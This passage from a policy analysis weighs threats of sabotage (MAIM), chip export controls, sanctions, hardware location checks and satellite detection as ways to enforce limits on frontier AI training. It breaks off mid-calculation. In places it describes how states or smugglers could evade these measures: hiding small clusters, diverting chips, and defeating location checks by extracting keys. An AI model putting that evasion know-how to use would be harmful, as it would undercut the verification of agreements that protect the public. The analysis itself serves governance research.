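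These comparisons suggest that a threat can work without an exact threshold, but they are much less useful when a state doesn't know what its rival is doing. If a cyberattack blacked out half of the United States, everyone would see it, and only the response would be uncertain. An AI company, however, could automate the last part of its research without any change visible outside the building. The legal comparison is weak for a similar reason, since a court hears evidence before it decides what was unreasonable.

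Hendrycks and Khoja say that inspections would make more precise lines possible. Abecassis had already pointed out that this plan is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but without inspections the threatening state may be unable to tell when to carry out the threat. For now, a capable intelligence agency can probably learn what it needs by spying, because the laboratories' security is lax, but this will stop working if they improve it.

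Partly automated research would raise questions about the line before any developer crossed it. Suppose a developer regularly published the share of its research that its own AI led under human supervision, and that share rose from 10 to 40 per cent in a year. The developer would not have crossed the line, which Hendrycks and Khoja draw at fully autonomous research. Publishing the figure would make the line somewhat easier to negotiate about, since governments would have a quantity to discuss and could ask other developers to measure it the same way.

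The figure would be hard to use as a trigger for sabotage, though. It would have risen by 30 percentage points without any single day on which an attack was clearly justified. A rival that set its limit at 50 or 80 per cent would be relying on the company's own definition of leading a piece of research. Developers would also stop publishing the figure if doing so could get a data centre sabotaged.

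### Who would dare to carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence reliable and find that MAIM clearly meets none of them. Several of the conditions concern retaliation. A country under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming, knows who launched them and has weapons that will survive to strike back. An attack by advanced AI might be impossible to trace, and nobody knows whether the victim could still respond.

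Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or attribution, because the sabotage comes before the rival has anything to attack with. This answers those items on the list, since a government may well hesitate to spend billions on a project that somebody will probably wreck, even if it never finds out who did it.

Anonymous sabotage is a poor warning, however. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited attacks to show the target that it has crossed a line. If the target doesn't know who damaged its cluster, it can't tell whose demands to meet, and it may mistake the damage for an ordinary fault. An attacker that wants its warning understood has to give up some deniability.

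Wildeford and Delaney argue that the target can deter the saboteur by threatening to retaliate. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China believed this, it might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use almost the same American threat as evidence that ambiguous threats work. But if the threat works, it protects American data centres from the sabotage that MAIM requires.

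Hendrycks and Khoja answer this objection least well. Their closest reply is that norms will change. Few people today regard building ASI as an act of war, they argue, but hardly anyone in 1930 would have accepted mutual assured destruction either. They reject RAND's description of MAIM threats as "unilateral and coercive" and say that stopping a bid for total dominance is self-defence. Third countries might come to agree, but the target decides whether to retaliate, and it has the least reason to agree.

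The target could also make sabotage harder. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States fortifies its AI projects, conceals their progress and commits itself to massive retaliation. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and fortifying AI infrastructure while formally promising not to attack China's. Another RAND proposal, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), would make the AI ecosystem more resilient without trying to restrict progress.

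Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists steps a government might take if it wanted MAIM to work, including forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can keep watching. That would be hard to defend in public, since the same security would help to keep out thieves. Hendrycks and Khoja note that protecting a project against every kind of sabotage would take much time and effort and make it less competitive. Sabotage would therefore remain possible for some time, though a government that expected to be attacked would presumably start on these protections early.

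### Would anyone gain a decisive lead?

Deterrence through threats of sabotage assumes that falling behind in AI is dangerous enough to be worth a fight. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this because, when they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models. Nuclear forces might also survive whatever a superintelligence could do to them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, which could turn a small lead into a huge one. That is a reason to worry even if past gaps were small, but it doesn't establish that the gap will grow. In a comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the 2025 paper accepts that nobody would have much reason for sabotage if everyone were confident the gap would stay small. The commenter adds that stealing a rival's model is arguably a form of MAIM,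 because it narrows the gap without destroying anything.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. An AI may propose a new material or drug in an afternoon, but people still have to test it and build a factory. Deterrence depends more on what governments believe than on who is right, and he finds that neither government yet expects a sudden, decisive shift. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why, apart from export controls, states were not already visibly threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects. One explanation is that governments did not yet accept the premises.

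Delaney later put his own guesses on the steps. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds ASI. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China attacks American AI projects, and if it does, a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying them gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

He describes the result as a 25 per cent chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But his second step already requires attacks that cause a six-month delay, so by his own definitions the chance of that delay is at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that attacks cause the delay and the United States also backs down. The other 17 points cover cases in which China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, which include the most dangerous ones.

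### When the target is a weaker state

Abecassis explicitly excludes unequal contests from his analysis, but his seven conditions for successful deterrence are useful for comparing a superpower with a weaker non-party. In the table, the threat against the superpower is tied to fully automated research, while the threat against the weaker non-party is tied to the size of its cluster, as under the MIRI treaties.

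| Condition | Rival superpower | Weaker non-party |
|---|---|---|
| The target can't succeed without crossing the line | Probably met | Met while training needs large clusters |
| The threatening side can monitor the line | Doubtful | Easier for large clusters than small ones |
| It can communicate the line clearly | Partly | Yes, as a number of chips |
| It has the capability to act | Enough to cause delay | Greater, with fewer sites and imported chips |
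| It has the will to act | Doubtful, given the risk of retaliation | Greater, unless the target has nuclear weapons or a strong ally |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | Doubtful | Depends on what the target wants from the cluster |
| The target weighs costs and benefits | Probably | Varies by government |

In most rows of the table, the non-party looks easier to deter, but much of the difference comes from the choice of red line. Abecassis recommends drawing the line at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, and seven months later he co-authored the MIRI draft treaty, which does so. A single powerful state could announce such a limit without a treaty.

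A weaker state is also less likely to reach ASI even if no one interferes. In the earlier example, the prize was worth 100 times the cost. If the state's chance of success is only 1 in 100, the project barely breaks even before anyone threatens it, and a small risk of sabotage should be enough to deter the government. But the same low chance of success gives the coalition less reason to attack, and this applies to most of the states that would be easiest to deter.

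Many governments would also want a cluster for ordinary purposes, such as running a business or monitoring their own citizens. Under a hardware limit, they would have to give up some of those uses too, so the RAND objection applies more strongly to such a limit than to a ban on automated research. The coalition could reduce what governments lose by complying if it offered them supervised chips or access to AI services. Abecassis suggests studying such inducements alongside threats.

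A threat only works if the target believes that giving in will end it. Under MAIM, two superpowers that both hold back have a reason to leave each other alone, because each can wreck the other's project. A small state outside the treaty that dismantles its cluster has no comparable way to hold the coalition to its word. It may fear that the next demand will be larger, and that fear could make the cluster seem more worth keeping.

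Claiming to enforce a rule could help here. If coalition members obey the same training limit, a non-party has some evidence that they aren't just protecting their own lead. If they also publish conditions for stopping, such as those in Article XII, the non-party knows what compliance would achieve. A lone superpower could publish conditions too, but it would be easier to believe if other governments could penalise it for breaking them. The non-party still has no say in the rule, and it may reasonably distrust states that already own most of the world's chips.

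Some states outside the treaty could make threats of their own. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, gives Vladimir Putin little chance of getting superintelligence first but expects him to threaten sabotage if the United States comes close. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state like Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. If Russia stayed outside the treaty, the coalition could threaten its clusters, but Russia could threaten the coalition's much larger ones in return.

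## Can sanctions and chip controls stop a non-party?

A coalition that wants to stop an unregistered cluster without attacking it can cut off the state's supply of chips or punish its government. Cutting off chips can work even if the government has no intention of backing down. Punishment, through lost trade, frozen assets or withdrawn alliances, works only if the government would rather lose the cluster than endure the punishment.

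### Five places to cut the supply

A few countries dominate each stage of the supply chain that ends in a trained model.

| Stage | Where the main suppliers are | Effect of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands; Japan for older types | Prevents new advanced factories, over years |
| Fabrication | Taiwan, South Korea, United States; China for less advanced chips | Leaves a state's own designs unmade, over months |
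| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Leaves processors short of data, once stockpiles run out |
| Finished chips | United States; China | Stops a cluster from growing, at once |
| Cloud access | United States, China and any country with large data centres | Ends rented computing within minutes |

Controls on the early stages of chipmaking are the hardest to evade and take the longest to have an effect. ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, are about the size of a bus and need the company's engineers to keep them running, so nobody is likely to smuggle one. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has still produced fairly advanced chips on older machines by printing each layer in several passes, which costs more and ruins more chips.

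High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The US government restricted its sale to China in December 2024, and Chinese companies are trying to make their own.

A state that can design AI chips but not make them needs a foreign manufacturer, which may not know who the chips are really for. In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made, apparently on an order from another Chinese company.

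The United States claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so it could enforce much of a cut-off alone. Its latest rules keep that claim, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It still needs the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of their own chipmaking machines, and the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press them to adopt American limits.

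### American controls on China and its neighbours

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since both tightened and loosened the restrictions. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the Nvidia H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory, in return for a 25 per cent payment to the government. In January 2026 a new rule ended the presumption that officials would refuse such sales and required them to review each case instead. The MIRI drafts would apply that presumption of refusal to every non-party.

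Between December and May, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and officials approved more than 879,000, according to licensing records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Few seem to have arrived. A Commerce Department official described shipments in July as very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). If sellers had delivered all the approved chips, one in every thousand would have been enough to build a cluster that could reach the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP ban threshold in about a month.

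Chinese companies could also rent access to AI chips they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips, and data centres there sold computing power to customers in China (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds*, 2026).

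BIS reversed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will give more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner needs a licence too. Exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless an American-owned company will use them. The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set chip limits for most of the world but which officials never enforced.

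The rule sets the amount at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores

990 × 16 = 15,840

so the limit is about 750 H100s. That is 47 times the size of cluster that the MIRI draft would put under inspection. A company renting slightly less than the limit could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about six weeks. The rule therefore makes it harder to rent a frontier cluster, but it leaves room for runs that the draft treaty would ban.

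The BIS rule on remote access to US AI chips includes one tool that a coalition would need: pressure on intermediary countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the US Commerce Department says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies.

This evidence is not a clean test of whether denying a country chips works. Approving 879,000 chips for China limits its supply without cutting it off, and China is the hardest country in the world to cut off. Under the MIRI draft, China would enforce the ban, so most non-parties would have no large supplier willing to sell to them.

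### A non-party with its own factories

If the United States and China both joined, only a few places outside the treaty, such as South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, would have advanced chip factories. All of them depend on imported machines, and all but Taiwan have formal defence treaties with the United States. It would be worse if China joined and then left.

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman who opposes new controls. He gives no source for the number. If each chip were equal to only a third of an H100, Huawei would be shipping about 1,000 H100-equivalents a day, so the number would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

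The column argues that the controls themselves caused this growth. It compares them to the American rules of 1998 that treated commercial satellites as weapons, after which foreign manufacturers advertised satellites free of American parts. The comparison is partly fair, since customers who can't buy a product have a strong reason to build their own. But it is a stronger objection to controls meant to preserve a commercial lead than to a treaty, whose members would be trying to gain time. Few countries could do what China has done, because China had a huge home market, an existing electronics industry and years to stockpile foreign machines.

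Against a state like this, sanctions and chip controls slow the growth of computing capacity but don't reduce what the state already has. Factories keep running until parts wear out, and owners can store spares. The coalition could limit how many chips the state adds each year, but that would help little unless superintelligence takes far more computing than anyone has yet used.

### A non-party that has to smuggle

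Most countries can't make AI chips and would have to get them from abroad, which smugglers have already shown is possible. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The number is very uncertain, but even 10,000 chips would be enough for a cluster that reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

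Single smuggling deals can also be large. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At the 2025 list price, $100 million buys about 3,200 H100s, though a smuggler would charge more. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

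These networks drew on a world market in which almost anyone outside a few countries could buy chips legally. Diversion should be much harder under a treaty, because inspectors would notice a missing rack. Enforcement would be weakest at the start, when millions of chips are already scattered around the world and nobody has a complete list. Rounds's bill, which the Senate has passed, would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fines. A coalition could copy this cheaply, because moving thousands of servers takes many people, any of whom could report it.

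Denial would probably keep a poor or isolated state from assembling 100,000 chips. It probably wouldn't keep a determined one from getting 1,000.

### Chips that report their location, or stop

Hardware could make smuggling easier to detect. The simplest method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that is built into it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so

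distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer. The smuggler could try to extract the chip's key and leave it in Malaysia on another device. The chip could also stop replying. The coalition would then know that the chip is missing but not where it is, and the chip would still work.

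Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, already covers more than 100,000 processors. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will require some overseas cloud providers to use it.

Legislation is less advanced. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion within a year of the bill becoming law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose periodic audits instead of a location signal, and would not require the audits to be unannounced. The bill doesn't require companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's 2026 report on the vote. In November Congress was still negotiating whether to include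 it in the annual defence bill.

The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Since Nvidia already sells a location tool, he is probably right that location checks are feasible, at least for honest customers.

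Switching a chip off against its owner's wishes is much harder. The usual proposal is an expiring licence, which stops the chip from working unless it regularly receives a signed renewal. The licence has to be short, because a large cluster could finish a banned run long before a monthly licence expired. The chip also has to resist tampering by an owner with a national laboratory and plenty of time to take it apart.

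Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a more ambitious version. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that enforces agreed rules and disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Governments would have to trust that the design had no hidden back door. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed.

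They would also have inspectors take apart perhaps one finished device in every thousand. If a manufacturer slipped n compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample included at least one would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of detection is 63 per cent for 1,000 devices but under 2 per cent for 16, the largest cluster that can go undeclared under the MIRI draft. Because the method is good at finding large frauds but nearly useless against small ones, verification would also rely on tracking chips through the supply chain and on national intelligence agencies.

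Nobody has deployed such a system, and a software update can't add a sealed enclosure to existing chips. The system would help only with new chips that a non-party later bought or smuggled, not with those it already owned or made itself. A government that feared a foreign off switch would have another reason to make its own chips.

### When punishment changes a government's mind

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), the best-known count of sanctions cases, covers 174 cases from the First World War to 2000 and finds at least partial success in 34 per cent. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the demand was modest, such as freeing a prisoner, and about 30 per cent of the time when the aim was to weaken a rival's military or force another major change of policy. Giving up a large AI cluster would usually be a major change of policy.

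Robert Pape thinks even this is far too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he accepted only five of the 40 successes that an earlier edition had found among 115 cases. He argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. Much of the dispute is about whether sanctions deserve credit when a government also feared an attack. Pape's stricter count is more relevant to a coalition that hopes to avoid force.

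Both counts leave out governments that gave in before anyone punished them. Daniel Drezner's "The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion" (2003) finds that coercion succeeds more often at the threat stage than after sanctions begin. His earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), finds that allies concede more than adversaries, because adversaries expect further disputes and don't want to look weak in them.

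Nicholas Miller applies this reasoning to nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s, American laws made it credible that a state seeking the bomb would lose aid and trade. Miller finds that sanctions since then have failed to stop programmes already under way, but that the threat of sanctions has deterred states that depend on the United States from starting one. Only governments with little to lose went ahead, and they are the ones in the records of failed sanctions.

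Records of imposed sanctions can understate how well sanctions work because they leave out governments that were deterred by the threat alone. Suppose 100 governments want a forbidden cluster, 90 drop the idea because they fear sanctions, and sanctions later persuade one of the remaining ten to stop. A study of only the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 10 per cent, although the policy had stopped 91 of the 100 governments.

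The threat worked on South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began seeking a nuclear bomb in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops from the country, and arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance and the financing of South Korea's nuclear power stations. South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976.

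Taiwan, which depended on the United States for defence and reactor fuel, promised in 1976 not to extract plutonium but secretly continued some of the work. The programme ended in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected and Washington made Taiwan shut down a research reactor. This success took more than a decade and depended on an informant. In both places the main threat was to withdraw protection, and a coalition can make that threat only to a state it protects.

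North Korea had no such tie to lose. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test, and North Korea had carried out five more by September 2017. By then the Council had banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped the country's fuel imports. Nearly all of its remaining trade was with China, which disliked the weapons but feared the government's collapse more.

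For AI, a threat of sanctions is most likely to work before a government has bought chips, hired staff and told its public that the cluster is a matter of national pride. The MIRI drafts do not commit anyone to imposing sanctions. A law that automatically cut off trade once the coalition found an undeclared cluster would make the threat more credible, but it would also make the sanctions harder to drop if the offender were a friendly state.

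### Trade bans written into treaties

Some treaties penalise countries that stay outside them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required its members to stop importing the main ones from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting those chemicals to non-parties in 1993. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. The trade ban probably helped, since a company in a non-party risked losing most of its customers. But nobody can say how much the ban would have achieved alone, because industry also found affordable substitutes, and members created a fund in 1990 to pay the costs of poorer countries. China and India joined the protocol soon after the fund was created.

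The Chemical Weapons Convention has a narrower rule. Since 2000 its members may not sell non-parties a listed group of chemicals useful for making weapons. Nearly every state has joined, but Egypt and North Korea have not, and Israel has signed without ratifying. Syria stayed out and built up a large stockpile, then joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes.

An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's rule letting members trade normally with a non-party that supplied data showing it met the same limits. This would suit a government that can't join for political reasons, such as Taiwan's. It would also give a compliant non-party a way to clear itself, which the MIRI drafts lack.

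### Stopping shipments

If banned goods are shipped anyway, treaty members can try to seize them in transit. The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to intercept cargo related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. More than 100 governments have endorsed it. They share intelligence, practise boarding ships and use their existing national laws, but the initiative gives them no new right to stop a foreign vessel.

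In December 2002, Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States let it go because it had no legal ground to keep the cargo. In October 2003, Germany and Italy diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts for Libya's nuclear programme. Libya renounced the programme two months later, although it had been negotiating with Britain and the United States for months before the seizure.

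AI chips would be harder to intercept than missiles. A standard eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the 1,250 servers in a cluster of 10,000 chips weigh roughly 160 tonnes. Two large cargo aircraft could carry the servers, which look like any other computer equipment. To stop a shipment, the coalition would need a tip about it or the cooperation of nearly every airport on the route.

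### What joining could offer

A coalition can also offer states benefits for joining. Scher and colleagues suggest security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions held back for states that these benefits fail to attract. Many governments want AI for medicine, business or administration, and they don't need to train frontier models for those uses.

Nuclear history is a reason for caution about offering the chips themselves. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India took the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from that reactor. A government could likewise accept supervised chips, expel the inspectors and keep the hardware. If the chips needed frequent licence renewals to keep working, the coalition could stop renewing the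 licences, but that depends on locks that nobody has yet tested against a state.

Renting out computing power from data centres in member states avoids the problem, because the coalition can end access the same day. But the offer is less attractive to the non-party, which would be trusting foreign governments with its data and could lose the service in a dispute unrelated to AI.

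## How would anyone know what a cluster is doing?

Under the MIRI drafts, a member needs "credible evidence" before it sabotages or attacks anything in a non-party. For an unregistered cluster, that means evidence that the cluster exists, that it is larger than the limit, and that someone is using it for prohibited work. Each is harder to establish than the one before. The coalition can photograph a large data centre from orbit and roughly estimate its computing power, but it can usually only guess what the computers are working on.

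The doubts multiply. Suppose an intelligence agency is 95 per cent sure that a building is a data centre. If it is, the agency is 80 per cent sure that it holds enough AI chips to break the limit, and if it does, 50 per cent sure that they are training a banned model. The agency's confidence in the whole accusation should then be

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.38

These numbers are invented, but a minister who mostly sees the photographs could easily think the case is much stronger than 38 per cent.

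### Finding the building

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large cluster needs a heavy power connection and a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, looks for these features in satellite photographs and checks them against building permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its public list of data centres covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 78 per cent. Intelligence agencies have better tools, but the owners of most sites on the list weren't trying to hide them.

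Satellite images are better for following a known site than for finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of a large data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the builder announced that the steel structures were complete, although an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months to complete, so an observer has many chances to notice the work. Finished halls may look too much like other big buildings for an analyst to pick them out without knowing roughly where to look. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that underwater data centres are also easier to detect during construction than after they are finished.

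Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that these methods fail for sites smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. The table combines their findings with training times at 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Finding the site from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide, though not impossible | 7 hours |
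| 10,000 | Mostly detectable if nobody is hiding it | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Resembles many ordinary commercial buildings | 29 days |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months |

The 10,000 figure rests on a single study, in which a computer program sorted satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and an agency with better images might detect data centres well below that size. But concealment can make larger sites harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

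The coalition should worry most about clusters in the 1,000 row, because they could complete a banned run in a month and satellites would probably not reveal them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) adds that newer training methods might let a developer spread a frontier run over many small sites.

Under Scher and colleagues' timetable for finding clusters, monitoring would reach those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. But the timetable depends on governments ordering owners to report their chips and sending inspectors to suspicious buildings. The coalition could do neither in a state outside the treaty, so it might never find some of the smaller clusters there.

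### Counting the chips

Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect more work would trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A tenth of those would make a very large hidden cluster. The records show only who bought a chip, who may no longer have it, and they don't cover chips that a non-party made for itself.

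*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the United States and China agree to restrict AI. The group estimates that in the year before the deal, China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A commenter quotes this 80 per cent range beneath the group's LessWrong post *additional research for plan a*, which says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects. Even 0.1 per cent of 20 million chips is 20,000. A small country that imported every chip would find hiding them much harder than China, which makes its own chips and has many data centres to hide them among.

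Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its size from outside. They count the cooling units and fans, work out how much heat these can remove, and infer the power supply and the number of chips. Epoch AI reckons that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, its estimates ran from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with an expected capacity of 300, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

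Errors of this size hardly matter under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, since a site large enough to stand out in a photograph would be hundreds of times over it. It matters more whether the machines inside are AI chips at all. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite images as unlikely to separate AI data centres from other kinds, so an ordinary cloud provider could look like a violator. Thermal images can help to show that a site is in use, because a working data centre's chips run and need cooling around the clock, which may keep it at nearly the same temperature day and night.

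To learn more, the coalition would need a source inside the project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes the methods that agencies have used against secret weapons programmes, such as recruiting informants and intercepting communications, along with tracing payments for researchers or rented chips. A single genuine message about a training run could reveal what the cluster is doing, even if years of photographs had not.

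Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international verification at every cluster size down to 16 H100-equivalents, but satellites only at 10,000 and above. They reason that even a carefully divided state project needs many people, any of whom might talk. This is optimistic for a police state, which could punish an engineer's relatives if the engineer talked. The drafts' offer of asylum would help with that problem, but it also gives people a reason to report a cluster that doesn't exist.

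### Training or ordinary use

Training and ordinary use both run the model on data, but only training then adjusts the model's weights. The same chips in the same building can do both, and the owner can switch between them without moving anything, so a photograph of the roof doesn't show which one is happening.

Chips in a large training run usually work in step and exchange results at regular intervals, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. When a cluster is serving customers, its power use follows their demand. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests that monitors may be able to distinguish AI development from deployment by measuring power draw. But useful measurements would probably require meters at the site, and an owner who knew about the test could try to defeat it.

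Current training methods also blur the distinction between training a model and using one. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, a model attempts a problem many times and is trained to favor the attempts that succeed. Producing those attempts takes much of the computing, and it is the same kind of work as answering customers. Automated research, Hendrycks's proposed red line, could also be missed by a test that correctly classified a cluster's activity as ordinary use, because a cluster running thousands of automated AI researchers would spend most of the day using an existing model. Yet this is the activity that rivals fear most.

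Scher and colleagues think that reliable checks on chip use will probably need continuous physical access, at least at first. Inspectors could count the chips, measure the traffic between them and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results matched. Treaty members would have to admit inspectors, including for challenge inspections, but a state outside the treaty has not agreed to let anyone in. The coalition would therefore have the least access to the clusters it most needed to inspect. Even in open countries, Epoch AI sometimes can't establish which company is using a data centre, let alone what the company is using it for.

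### Arnold's objection to deterrence

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that MAIM requires the United States and China to observe each other's AI development more closely than either can. If China stockpiled chips for a nationwide cloud service, for example, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. American agencies might also overlook a new model design until China had won.

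He gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model built comparatively cheaply. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and it takes place in many laboratories at once. Finally, the spying can cause a crisis, because a government that discovers foreign agents in its AI companies can't easily tell whether they came to monitor the work or to steal it.

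*Wuhan's AI Development*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that DeepSeek's success shows the United States and its allies have no reliable system for tracking Chinese AI.

Like Mazarr, Arnold fears that doubtful intelligence will encourage early attacks, and adds that each side may strike because it expects the other to. He still regards MAIM as a useful starting point, and wants governments to track more indicators and agree on clear thresholds for action.

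Uncertainty about a rival's progress is a problem in any AI race, as a defender of MAIM can reply, but a commitment to sabotage makes it riskier. Without a sabotage doctrine, Washington would still be guessing about Beijing's progress, and a frightened government might still attack, so better observation would be valuable under almost any policy. But a government that overestimates its rival and has no commitment to sabotage will most likely spend more on its own AI. That could also be very dangerous, if MIRI is right about superintelligence, but it leaves time to discover the mistake. A government committed to sabotage may discover the mistake only after damaging a data centre that was serving ordinary customers.

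Some of Arnold's objections are weaker against a treaty. A coalition that limits hardware doesn't have to judge how close a non-party is to superintelligence, and it would have little reason to steal technology from a state well behind it. His point about speed still applies in full once a large cluster is running.

### A hundred suspect sites

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when real violations are rare. As an illustration, suppose the coalition has a list of 100 suspect sites, of which two are really violating the limits. Its intelligence correctly flags 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites. On average it will produce

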